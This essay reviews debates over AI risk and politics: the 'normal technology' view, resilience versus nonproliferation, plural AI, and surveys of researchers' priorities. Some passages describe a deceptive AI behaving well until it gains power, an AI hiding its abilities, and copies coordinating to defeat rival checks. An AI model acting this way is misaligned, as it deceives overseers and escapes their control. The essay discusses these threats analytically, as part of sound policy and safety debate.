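People who fear AI-enabled coups or gradual disempowerment doubt that institutions will adjust to AI in time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect institutions to have decades to adjust. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly, and left people in control. They think people can keep control of AI too, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

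### Why change might be slow

AI methods can improve quickly, but companies then have to build products with them, and people have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because they had to redesign their factories around production lines and train workers differently. Adoption of AI is similarly slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen safely on real roads.

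Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on this slowness to prevent misaligned takeover. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before putting it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could pass such tests by behaving well until it had enough power. They call deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help catch it. They describe catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that further research could show that the risk is zero.

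Narayanan and Kapoor's account also depends on companies suffering when they are careless. This happened with self-driving cars. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more cautious Waymo took the lead. Social media companies faced far fewer consequences, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some uses of AI will resemble social media. These would probably include uses that damage elections or the press, since that damage builds up gradually and has many causes. Markets and regulators would then be least reliable at preventing the harms that most threaten democracy.

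Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding matter far more than catastrophes, because these harms come from people using AI for their own ends. Ordinary democratic failure is therefore more central to their threat model than to most others.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences for developers or bans on models that anyone can download. They expect these policies to grow more intrusive as training gets cheaper and to leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, or improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Against bioterrorism, for example, they would restrict dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA, measures that help whether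 or not the attacker uses AI.

They also object on grounds of moral legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that superintelligence is coming. But the people who would bear the risk have not consented to it either, and they could reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe.

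In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI was affecting the economy slowly but thought its dangers called for extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that one such measure will lead to another, until governments decide which AI research people may publish.

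One of their examples partly undercuts that fear. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. The government overreached, but the restrictions did not keep growing. Court rulings and the executive's own decisions eventually reversed them, and encryption now protects online banking.

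Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience demands a lot of the state. A president can restrict a few companies with one order, but making society resilient requires Congress to pass laws and provide funding, and agencies to coordinate with one another and with thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. They say that decades of added procedures and veto points have weakened American state capacity, which is partly why drastic executive action looks tempting.

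Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 hospitals have a security flaw that a new AI model can find, and restrictions keep the model away from criminals for six months. If a fifth of the hospitals still at risk fix the flaw each month, about 2,600 remain exposed when the restrictions fail. If only a twentieth do, about 7,400 remain exposed. Restrictions can give hospitals time to fix the flaw, but the delay helps little if nobody gets them to act.

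Others reach similar conclusions despite being more worried about the risks. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, grants that AI could help terrorists and that a single attack might kill millions, but denies that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the danger. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* responds to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. It warns that limiting access to such models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies without making insecure systems any safer.

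A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that the case against early restrictions does not apply to laws on harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes.

### What the AI of 2026 has overtaken

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Mathematics is now a conspicuous exception. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists two results from that year, a computer-checked solution to one Millennium Prize problem and a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. An Anthropic mathematician found the Riemann proof while working with the company's model Claude. This partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use it, though it is hard to say how much the mathematician contributed.

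Narayanan and Kapoor also described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. But Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has doubled every three or four months since 2024, an eight- to sixteenfold increase per year. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor considered it an open question whether AI could speed up AI research in this way.

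Their economic expectations have held up better. When they replied to Thompson in May 2026, US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Their two most specific predictions were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's results on mathematical proofs and software tasks do not test either prediction.

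Narayanan has become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a repeating cycle. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, had earlier quoted him as saying that it would follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. By July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

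Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published the latest statement of this view in November. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a research organisation to study how society can adapt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. They now say that institutions need serious reform as well as protection. They also object that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both assume a superintelligence would sweep institutions aside.

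To track recursive self-improvement, some researchers give AI agents open-ended research to do. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. This is a useful check on scores from tasks with answers a computer can verify, but the models are improving so fast that the result may not hold for long.

Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their technical expectations but kept resilience at the centre of their policy. This could mean that their politics matter more to them than their forecasts, although they would say that the bottlenecks remain. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) shows that different forecasts can lead to similar policies. It rejects their picture of AI, arguing that effects may be gradual only at first, yet concludes that their policies may be right because slowing its own defences would be too dangerous for a country facing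 such an abnormal technology.

Williams shares many of the sceptics' doubts, but he points out that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Even a sceptic who is right that institutions have decades to adapt would still have to plan for the possibility that they have only a few years.

### Whether society will respond in time

In late 2023, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch, objected that many arguments about AI catastrophe assume society will overlook the danger or do little about it until too late. He thought governments' actions already contradicted this assumption. Governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, and he saw no reason AI would be an exception, though he did not expect the rules to be wise. If he was right, AI safety researchers would achieve more by improving the laws that were coming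 anyway than by raising the alarm.

Some influential forecasts left politics out. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, published models that used trends in computing to predict when powerful AI would arrive. The models did not account for the possibility that public alarm would slow those trends.

Society may still respond too late, because people react to accidents and near misses. There may be none if AI goes from useful to overwhelming within months, or if a system hides its abilities. Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing to someone who already expects gradual progress with plenty of warnings.

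Governments can also respond badly, because politicians who need to be seen doing something may adopt whatever measure is available. How much that matters depends on technical beliefs. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard and time is short sees a clumsy law as a wasted chance, while someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time may see it as the greater danger.

Barnett's argument is weaker for threats that come from governments. Voters may demand rules for a technology that could kill them, but a president's supporters may not mind if he uses AI to investigate his opponents. The government would also have to restrain itself. Bermeo found that gradual attacks on democracy seldom provoke mass resistance, which is a reason to expect little response.

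### Spreading AI widely

If governments are a large part of the danger, there is reason to seek defences that do not depend on them. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially ones that need no central authority. For example, cleaner indoor air slows airborne pandemics whatever their origin, and mathematically checked software is harder for anyone to hack, yet neither gives a government new power over its citizens.

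Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, nevertheless saw a possible need for emergency limits on AI computing. In January 2025 he suggested that, if making people legally liable for harm from AI proved insufficient, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. States would have to build this system in advance and trust one another not to abuse it.

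In *Two AI futures to choose from* (2026), the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam contrasts a "singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people build a single all-powerful AI first, with a "plural" world, which is safe because almost everyone has powerful AI. He thinks history favours the plural world. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he calls concentrated power the greatest risk. He argues that broad access lets defenders secure their own systems, that competition between companies makes a monopoly less likely, and that developers could use one another's AI systems to check their own.

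Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up hearing how its government had lied to his family. He cites another AI researcher's observation that people from such backgrounds fear the concentration of power far more than its spread. His case is only one example, but it shows how political experience could shape a threat model. His reasons are not only political, since he says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, which many advocates of central control do believe.

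The idea of having AI systems check one another comes from constitutions, which set ambitious people against each other. Those checks work partly because no politician can do much alone, and gathering allies attracts attention. An AI system might instead copy itself and coordinate with the copies. Rival systems would have to detect every such attempt, and they might share weaknesses if developers trained them in similar ways.

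### Dickens's reply

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, also fears that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will end personal freedom, but he would rather governments agreed not to build it. He distinguishes giving many people their own AI from putting one dominant AI under a democratic government or a popular vote, though people call both democratic AI. The second arrangement could let a majority impose its wishes on minorities, even in a country with free elections.

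Somebody would have to build superintelligence before everyone could have it, and might decide not to share it. To avoid this, Dickens sketches a gradual process in which developers give everyone a capable AI assistant, make a small improvement, share the improved version and repeat. Each improvement has to be so small that a developer who kept the newest model to itself could not defeat everyone else's older ones. He gives this perhaps a 1–10% chance of solving the problem.

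A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests how small the steps must be. Let *s* be the developer's share of the world's AI chips, *p* the fraction of everyone else's chips used in the resistance, and *g* how many times more effective the new AI model is than the old one. The others can hold out if *g* × *s* is less than *p* × (1 − *s*). The table gives the value *g* must stay below.

| Developer's share of chips | Everyone else resists | Half of the rest resist |
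|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In the last case, the developer would win even without a better model. If attacking takes half as many resources as defending, every figure in the table falls by half. Besides slow technical progress, the plan therefore needs limits on who owns chips and some assurance that rivals will unite.

Dickens concludes that spreading AI safely would require most of what a ban requires, including a treaty between countries, a way to monitor chips and a means of shutting down developers who break the rules. He thinks spreading AI would be riskier than a pause and no easier to arrange. This is a strong objection to distributing superintelligence as a way to avoid central control. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect a single new model to overpower the rest of society.

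Dickens adds that even if people kept their freedom, superintelligent systems with different goals might fight wars or threaten torture to achieve them. Dickens also argues that personal AI assistants would do little for beings that cannot assert their rights, such as factory-farmed chickens, which won't have assistants.

### AI for citizens and AI for governments

Spreading AI could also change how much control citizens have over politicians. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) describes a good outcome in which people use AI agents to check politicians' claims, compare them with past statements and track how politicians spend public money. Brazilian activists launched a similar project in 2016. Their software, Rosie, checks legislators' expense claims and publishes suspicious ones.

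Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who investigated political questions with AI got better at telling true information from false. But they improved about as much as people do with an ordinary internet search, which voters have had for decades. Information is also only part of the problem. Greg Gianforte won his election in Montana even though voters could know that he had assaulted a reporter.

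In the bad outcome, AI makes surveillance cheap. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people near the end of the regime. At the same ratio, a government would need nearly six million people to watch a country of 330 million. AI would let it assign an agent to every citizen without hiring anyone. Page mentions evidence that this has begun in China, where a study of government purchases found that local unrest increased demand for facial recognition.

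Page says the good outcome requires that AI agents serve their users and that competition and transparency keep AI companies from biasing what the agents say. A government that wanted surveillance could weaken both conditions by pressuring the companies. It also has an organisational advantage, since one ministry can buy a surveillance system while millions of citizens must each decide to check on the ministry. This is Olson's collective action problem again, although one group of activists can do the checking for everybody, as in Brazil.

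### The politics of expecting institutions to cope

These writers distrust central control for different reasons, but their arguments all depend on some institutions continuing to work. The table shows the implied answers to the five questions about political assumptions for three of their positions.

| | Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Social response (Barnett) | Plural AI (Naam) |
|---|---|---|---|
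| Who acts? | Many regulators, companies and local defenders | Governments under public pressure | Competing developers and billions of users |
| What must the state be able to do? | Pay for and coordinate defences | Notice warnings and write usable rules | Prevent monopoly without taking control itself |
| Whose consent counts? | Anyone whose freedom a rule limits | Voters | Users who choose their own AI |
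| Why would people cooperate? | Many defences help even if others do nothing | Shared fear makes action popular | Each has a reason to check its rivals |
| What if an actor turns bad? | Courts and other regulators resist | Voters replace the government | Other people's AI systems resist |

The answers about bad actors are the most vulnerable, since a leader can capture the courts, as Turkey's did, and partisan voters may let him. Naam's answer does not rely on officials, but a government can still order companies to cut off its critics or seize the data centres that run their AI. Spreading authority helps because capturing many regulators takes longer than capturing one, but the extra time is useful only if voters or judges are willing to use it.

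Both resilience and plural AI also need defence to keep pace with attack. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software tools have long found security flaws faster than any human could, and that defenders learned to use these tools first on their own systems. They concede that AI might temporarily upset this balance, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Whether AI finds flaws faster than it can repair them is a technical question, but a small hospital's access to the repairs depends on who pays for them. A pathogen released by one person could spread even through countries that had paid for their own defences.

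## What studies of the field's texts find

Several researchers have looked for unstated political premises in the field's writings. They come to different conclusions, partly because they read very different texts.

### Values that could justify an emergency

The best-known critique came from two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), later revised as a book chapter (2024), Cremer and Kemp examined the most cited and most widely read works on existential risk, such as Bostrom's papers and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. They did not sample texts systematically. They describe an "ideal type", a simplified picture that no single text has to match in every detail.

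They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that exploring ways of living beyond the human is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the belief that we should aim for the largest possible sum of well-being. Strong longtermism is the belief that, in at least some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the distant future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk fits this approach because it counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe in itself. Under that definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would be in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war.

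Few people seem to hold this combination of views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association's members, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp also point out that billionaires fund much of the field and that most of it is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They accept that an unpopular moral theory may be true, but they object to letting a small minority use its theory to decide which risks everyone else should take.

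Cremer and Kemp worry even more about the remedies. Governments facing a threat often claim emergency powers and then keep them, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still support much of American surveillance. Because of the threat of sudden nuclear war, the president alone has the power to launch the country's missiles. One study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. A fear of human extinction could justify far greater powers, and Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring autocrat could easily use Bostrom's case for universal surveillance.

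They blame this danger partly on the field's practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous future populations. If there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would save 10⁵⁴ × 0.01 ÷ 10²⁰ = 10³² expected lives. In such a calculation, the freedom of the eight billion people now alive carries almost no weight.

But a permanent tyranny would also ruin most of that future. Let *V* be the value of the future, *e* the amount by which surveillance lowers the risk of extinction, *t* the amount by which it raises the risk of permanent tyranny, and *k* the share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy. Leaving aside the harm to people alive now, surveillance is worthwhile if

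*V* × (*e* − *k* × *t*) > 0

Whether this is true does not depend on the size of *V*. If surveillance lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point and tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value, surveillance is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 1.25 points. The values that Cremer and Kemp criticise raise the stakes, but the answer depends on a political assumption. Longtermists who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions because one of them trusts the state more.

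People in the field have answered other parts of the critique. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that nobody needs longtermism to worry about a danger that could kill people alive today. This is a good defense of someone like Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence soon. Ord answers the charge of imposing values much as Soares does. He wants humanity to reach safety first and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot decide which dangers to remove first without already having some idea of what is worth protecting.

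Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology. As a counterexample, they cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War but states largely gave up as a weapon after a 1976 treaty. The accusation was reasonable in 2021 but out of date by 2024, because the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and Yudkowsky had called for a much longer halt. Some researchers had therefore come closer to their critics' view on this point, although enforcing a halt would require the kind of inspections and exceptional powers that Cremer and Kemp fear.

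### Missing politics and unstated politics

Academic papers on AI and extinction contain very little discussion of politics. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of scholarly work, Scopus and Web of Science, in September 2024. They got 233 results and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, noting how it defined AI, how it estimated the timing and probability of disaster, and which economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

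Almost none of the papers discussed such conditions. One of the few that did compared an uncontrollable superintelligence to the corporate economy, which already steers people's behaviour in pursuit of a return on capital. Most papers described AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. None based its scenario on conflicts over chips, right-wing populism or the concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure.

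The result fits the suspicion that researchers overlook politics, but it is partly due to how the papers were chosen. Search terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI" favour papers about machines over papers about governments. The main reports on AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment came out in 2025, after the search. Yudkowsky, Soares and Critch published their arguments about pivotal acts on online forums, which the databases do not cover. Bareis and colleagues also tend to write that "many" or "few" papers share a feature without giving a number, which makes it hard to tell how common the exceptions were.

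People bring up politics more often in conversation, though it is easy to miss. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues groups arguments about existential risk by the causal story they rely on. It has no separate category for political premises, but several of the stories include a political step. The table lists five of these stories and the number of arguments that use each.

| Causal story | Side | Arguments | Political step |
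|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | None |
| AI advances faster than safety work | Pessimistic | 9 | Governance and public understanding lag behind |
| A few organisations or states control powerful AI | Pessimistic | 7 | They use it to monitor and subjugate people |
| People can oversee AI and shut it down | Optimistic | 4 | Societies already restrain powerful agents with laws |
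| Physical limits prevent a fast takeover | Optimistic | 2 | Society has time to debate and respond |

The most common pessimistic story moves from a machine with the wrong goals to the end of humanity without mentioning any institution that might have intervened. Koçak and colleagues classify the second and fifth stories as being about how quickly AI will advance, even though both depend on how quickly governments and the public react. A count of only openly political arguments would miss them.

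The study lists 28 arguments under the heading of human misuse, power and governance, compared with 64 about whether engineers can align and control AI. None of the nine causal stories under the misuse heading involves an elected leader who uses AI to weaken courts or elections.

Political disagreement is easier to see when the subject is jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate many jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the damage will correct itself without deliberate policy. Koçak and colleagues accurately classify both questions as causal, but the second is also about what governments need to do. Many of the podcast's guests do not work on AI safety, so this is better evidence about the public debate than about the field.

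### Who is entitled to act

A belief about who is entitled to act would count as a value judgement in that study, and speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated. Manifestos state such beliefs more openly. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three along four dimensions, each representing one camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants the communities affected by technology to help shape it.

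| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Probable extinction unless development halts | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Whoever builds superintelligence gains power briefly, then everyone loses | Markets and entrepreneurs make everyone better off | Existing elites gain unless others resist |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research from people | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is never neutral, and some of it should not exist |
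| Who should shape events | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs, free of regulation | Affected communities |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless the right people intervene. This stretches the word, since a doctor who says that a patient will die without treatment is not a fatalist, and MIRI would have no reason to call for a halt if it thought a halt was impossible. The last row of the comparison is more useful. The three camps disagree about which dangers are real and also about who may legitimately deal with them.

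MIRI's view of the social order suggests how a technical belief can make a political danger a lower priority. If whoever builds superintelligence soon loses control of it, it hardly matters whether the builder was a democrat or a dictator, and working to prevent coups has little point. This favours the explanation that technical beliefs come first. But MIRI is only one organisation, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who also fear losing control of AI, still worry about a totalitarian state with a monopoly on it.

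### Counting what researchers neglect

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a larger collection, gives a rough idea of which dangers people list. It gathers existing classifications of AI risk and sorts their contents into 24 subdomains. Version 4, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced in its *Repository Update* (2025) in December 2025, added nine frameworks, bringing the collection to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. These documents seem to focus much less on machines than the 81 papers on extinction do, since they attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both.

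The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in a third of the frameworks. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. More than three-quarters of the frameworks discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, the broad category that contains both "power centralization" and "governance failure". That figure is weak evidence of how often either one appears, since a framework that mentioned only job losses or the electricity used by data centres would also count.

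A gap in one framework is weak evidence of a blind spot. A framework that covered eight of the 24 subdomains at random would have about a 43% chance of leaving out both power centralization and governance failure ((16 ÷ 24) × (15 ÷ 23)).

Power centralization does seem to get little attention in government documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents, mostly from the US federal government, against the same 24 subdomains. Governance failure was among the five subdomains covered in the most documents, and power centralization was among the five covered in the fewest.

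The model tended to overstate the coverage in documents that used the language of governance. Since laws and policies are full of such language, this bias may have raised the score for governance failure. It is less likely to explain the low score for power centralization. Governments may have little reason to list their own growing power as a risk. These documents show the priorities of officials and legislators, which may differ from those of safety researchers.

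The definitions matter at least as much as the counts. Slattery and colleagues define governance failure as regulation and oversight that cannot keep pace with AI. They define power centralization as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful systems, and so distributing the benefits unfairly. These definitions cover a slow regulator and a monopoly, but an elected president who used AI to find grounds for prosecuting opponents would not fit either very well and might be classified under disinformation and surveillance. When classifying risks by cause, Slattery and colleagues set aside "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad to code.

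Ordinary democratic failure has no category of its own among the 24 subdomains, which Slattery and colleagues recommend using as a checklist when designing AI products. A company could therefore complete the checklist without considering how its product might help a leader who was dismantling the courts.

Counts of mentions also do not measure effort, since a risk that appears on every list may get less work than one that is rarely listed. The repository can count a risk whether a framework gives it one sentence or a long chapter, and it does not record how likely or severe each risk is.

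### Whether talk of extinction serves the powerful

Bareis and colleagues argue that AI companies promote stories about uncontrollable AI because such stories make their products seem powerful and raise the value of their businesses. Meanwhile, politicians have less time for monopolies or for police use of AI against vulnerable groups. Writers in Noema and Tech Policy Press have made similar charges, as has the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.

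Companies may well benefit from this kind of publicity, but the laws that follow can hurt them. Bareis and colleagues' examples include SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have required companies to test their models for safety and made them legally liable for some disasters. Several of the largest AI companies opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Bareis and colleagues also include Andreessen, a rich investor in AI, among the people whose political connections helped put existential risk at the centre of US policymaking. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev chose his manifesto to represent the camp that dismisses such fears and opposes regulation, and he evidently saw more to gain from mocking the idea of existential risk than from spreading it.

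Experiments can test whether talk of extinction distracts the public. It is harder to establish whether researchers believe in the danger because it suits their sponsors. Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither company can have given him the idea. But donors can shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding people whose fears they already share. Cremer and Kemp calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. That much money could easily affect which threat models got a research team, even if every researcher was sincere.

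The critics' politics seem to influence their threat models in much the same way. DAIR assumes that technology will strengthen existing inequalities unless people resist, and it gives priority to the dangers that unequal power produces. Cremer and Kemp distrust governments in emergencies, so they rank the abuse of emergency powers high. They have more confidence in citizens, citing evidence that democracies prevent famines and that a diverse group can solve problems better than a more skilled but less diverse one. Bareis and colleagues ask whether people who warn about AI have a personal, financial or political interest in doing so. It is fair to ask the same of the critics, who compete for some of the same public attention and research money.

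Some of these assumptions are also open to doubt. Cremer and Kemp expect democracy to restrain extreme measures, but an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act by large majorities. They could reply that they want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people deliberate at length, and that a frightened legislature is a poor substitute. Such assemblies may show more restraint, but they have rarely made decisions in an emergency.

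Finding a political premise in an argument, whether from MIRI or DAIR, does not refute the argument or explain why the person making it believes it.

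## What surveys and experiments show about researchers' politics and priorities

People often describe AI safety as a libertarian field that distrusts government. One of Critch's readers used this idea to explain why some of the founders had dismissed regulation. Even if the description is accurate, we can't predict from it how a researcher will rank the dangers. One libertarian might expect governments to bungle a ban and so put more hope in technical work, while another might fear what governments would do with powerful AI and so worry most about coups.

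### Are the researchers libertarians?

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. According to its write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four researchers and two effective altruists called themselves conservative. The write-up gives no figure for libertarians, partly because many people wrote in unusual labels that were grouped as "other." Since more than half of the researchers called themselves progressive, libertarians can't have been a majority unless a fair number of people were both.

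AE Studio also scored everyone on three moral values: compassion, traditionalism and liberty. People with high liberty scores prize individual freedom, resist heavy government control and support a right to personal wealth. The scores in both groups formed roughly a bell curve. Alignment researchers leaned slightly towards liberty and effective altruists slightly away from it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the alignment researchers' lean was far too slight to show a libertarian consensus.

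Although the researchers valued liberty, more than 60% agreed with a statement supporting "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The statement did not specify who would do the pausing, so people who hoped that companies would stop voluntarily could agree with it without trusting any government.

The libertarian label fits the readers of LessWrong somewhat better. In *2022 Survey Results*, a site census run by a member called Screwtape, libertarians were the largest political group. By the 2024 census, liberals had overtaken them.

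| Political label | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 27.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 33.9% | 27.5% |
| Social democrat | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Socialist | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| People who answered | 165 | 258 |

With samples this small, chance could easily account for the fall in libertarians, and the rise in liberals is at the edge of what chance would usually produce. Political labels are also a poor guide to the policies people support. On five-point scales where 3 was neutral, the 2022 respondents averaged 2.7 on taxes and 2.8 on the minimum wage, very slightly favoring lowering both. But their average support for a basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, was 3.7.

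The 2024 figures seem to be the newest. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) stayed open until January 2026, but LessWrong's list, *Surveys*, still had no results from it in June.

None of these samples is random. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. A researcher who avoids those sites, perhaps because of the politics there, would probably never have seen the survey. A bigger problem with the censuses is that most respondents are not AI researchers. Only 18% worked or studied in AI in 2022, and 15% in 2024. Participation also fell from 3,083 people in 2016 to 279 in 2024, and the few who still answer may be unusual.

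The surveys are good enough to reject the idea that nearly everyone in the field is a libertarian, but they provide little evidence about trust in government. Two people who call themselves liberal can disagree about whether a government could find a hidden data centre.

### Which catastrophes researchers expected in 2020

In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or an "other" option, had been the cause. Seventy-five replied.

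1. A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
2. Many AI systems that seek influence end up in control.
3. People hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals, and lose the ability to steer society.
4. Advances in AI lead to or worsen a war, which causes the catastrophe.
5. Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers were almost the same for all five scenarios, between 10% and 12.5%, with 20% for "other". But respondents disagreed sharply, so the similar medians don't mean that individuals thought the scenarios were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

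The researchers disagreed, with a typical answer differing from the average by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. If they had been completely polarised, with six equal camps each certain of a different option, each option would have averaged about 17%. One sixth of the researchers would have been 83 points above that average and the rest 17 points below it, for a typical difference of about 28 points. The actual differences were therefore about a third to two thirds as large as under complete polarisation. The researchers' median confidence was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

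Political assumptions could produce this kind of disagreement, but so could different beliefs about how AI works, and the published results include nothing about the respondents' politics. The list of scenarios also had no option for a president or chief executive using AI to take over a democracy, although war and misuse both involve human decisions and the third scenario resembles gradual disempowerment. Respondents who feared such a takeover had to put it under misuse or "other", and "other" had the highest median of all. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in any public write-up.

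Misaligned AI was still the main concern. The median respondent gave the first three scenarios a combined probability of 50%. But 69% said that since entering the field they had become less inclined to expect the first, a sudden takeover by a single system. They may have come to doubt that it would happen, or decided that something else would happen first.

### What field leaders wanted in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the February 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees whether the field should put more or fewer resources into addressing each of several dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers.

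AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, ranked first with an average score of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14. When asked to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, attendees most often chose advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen.

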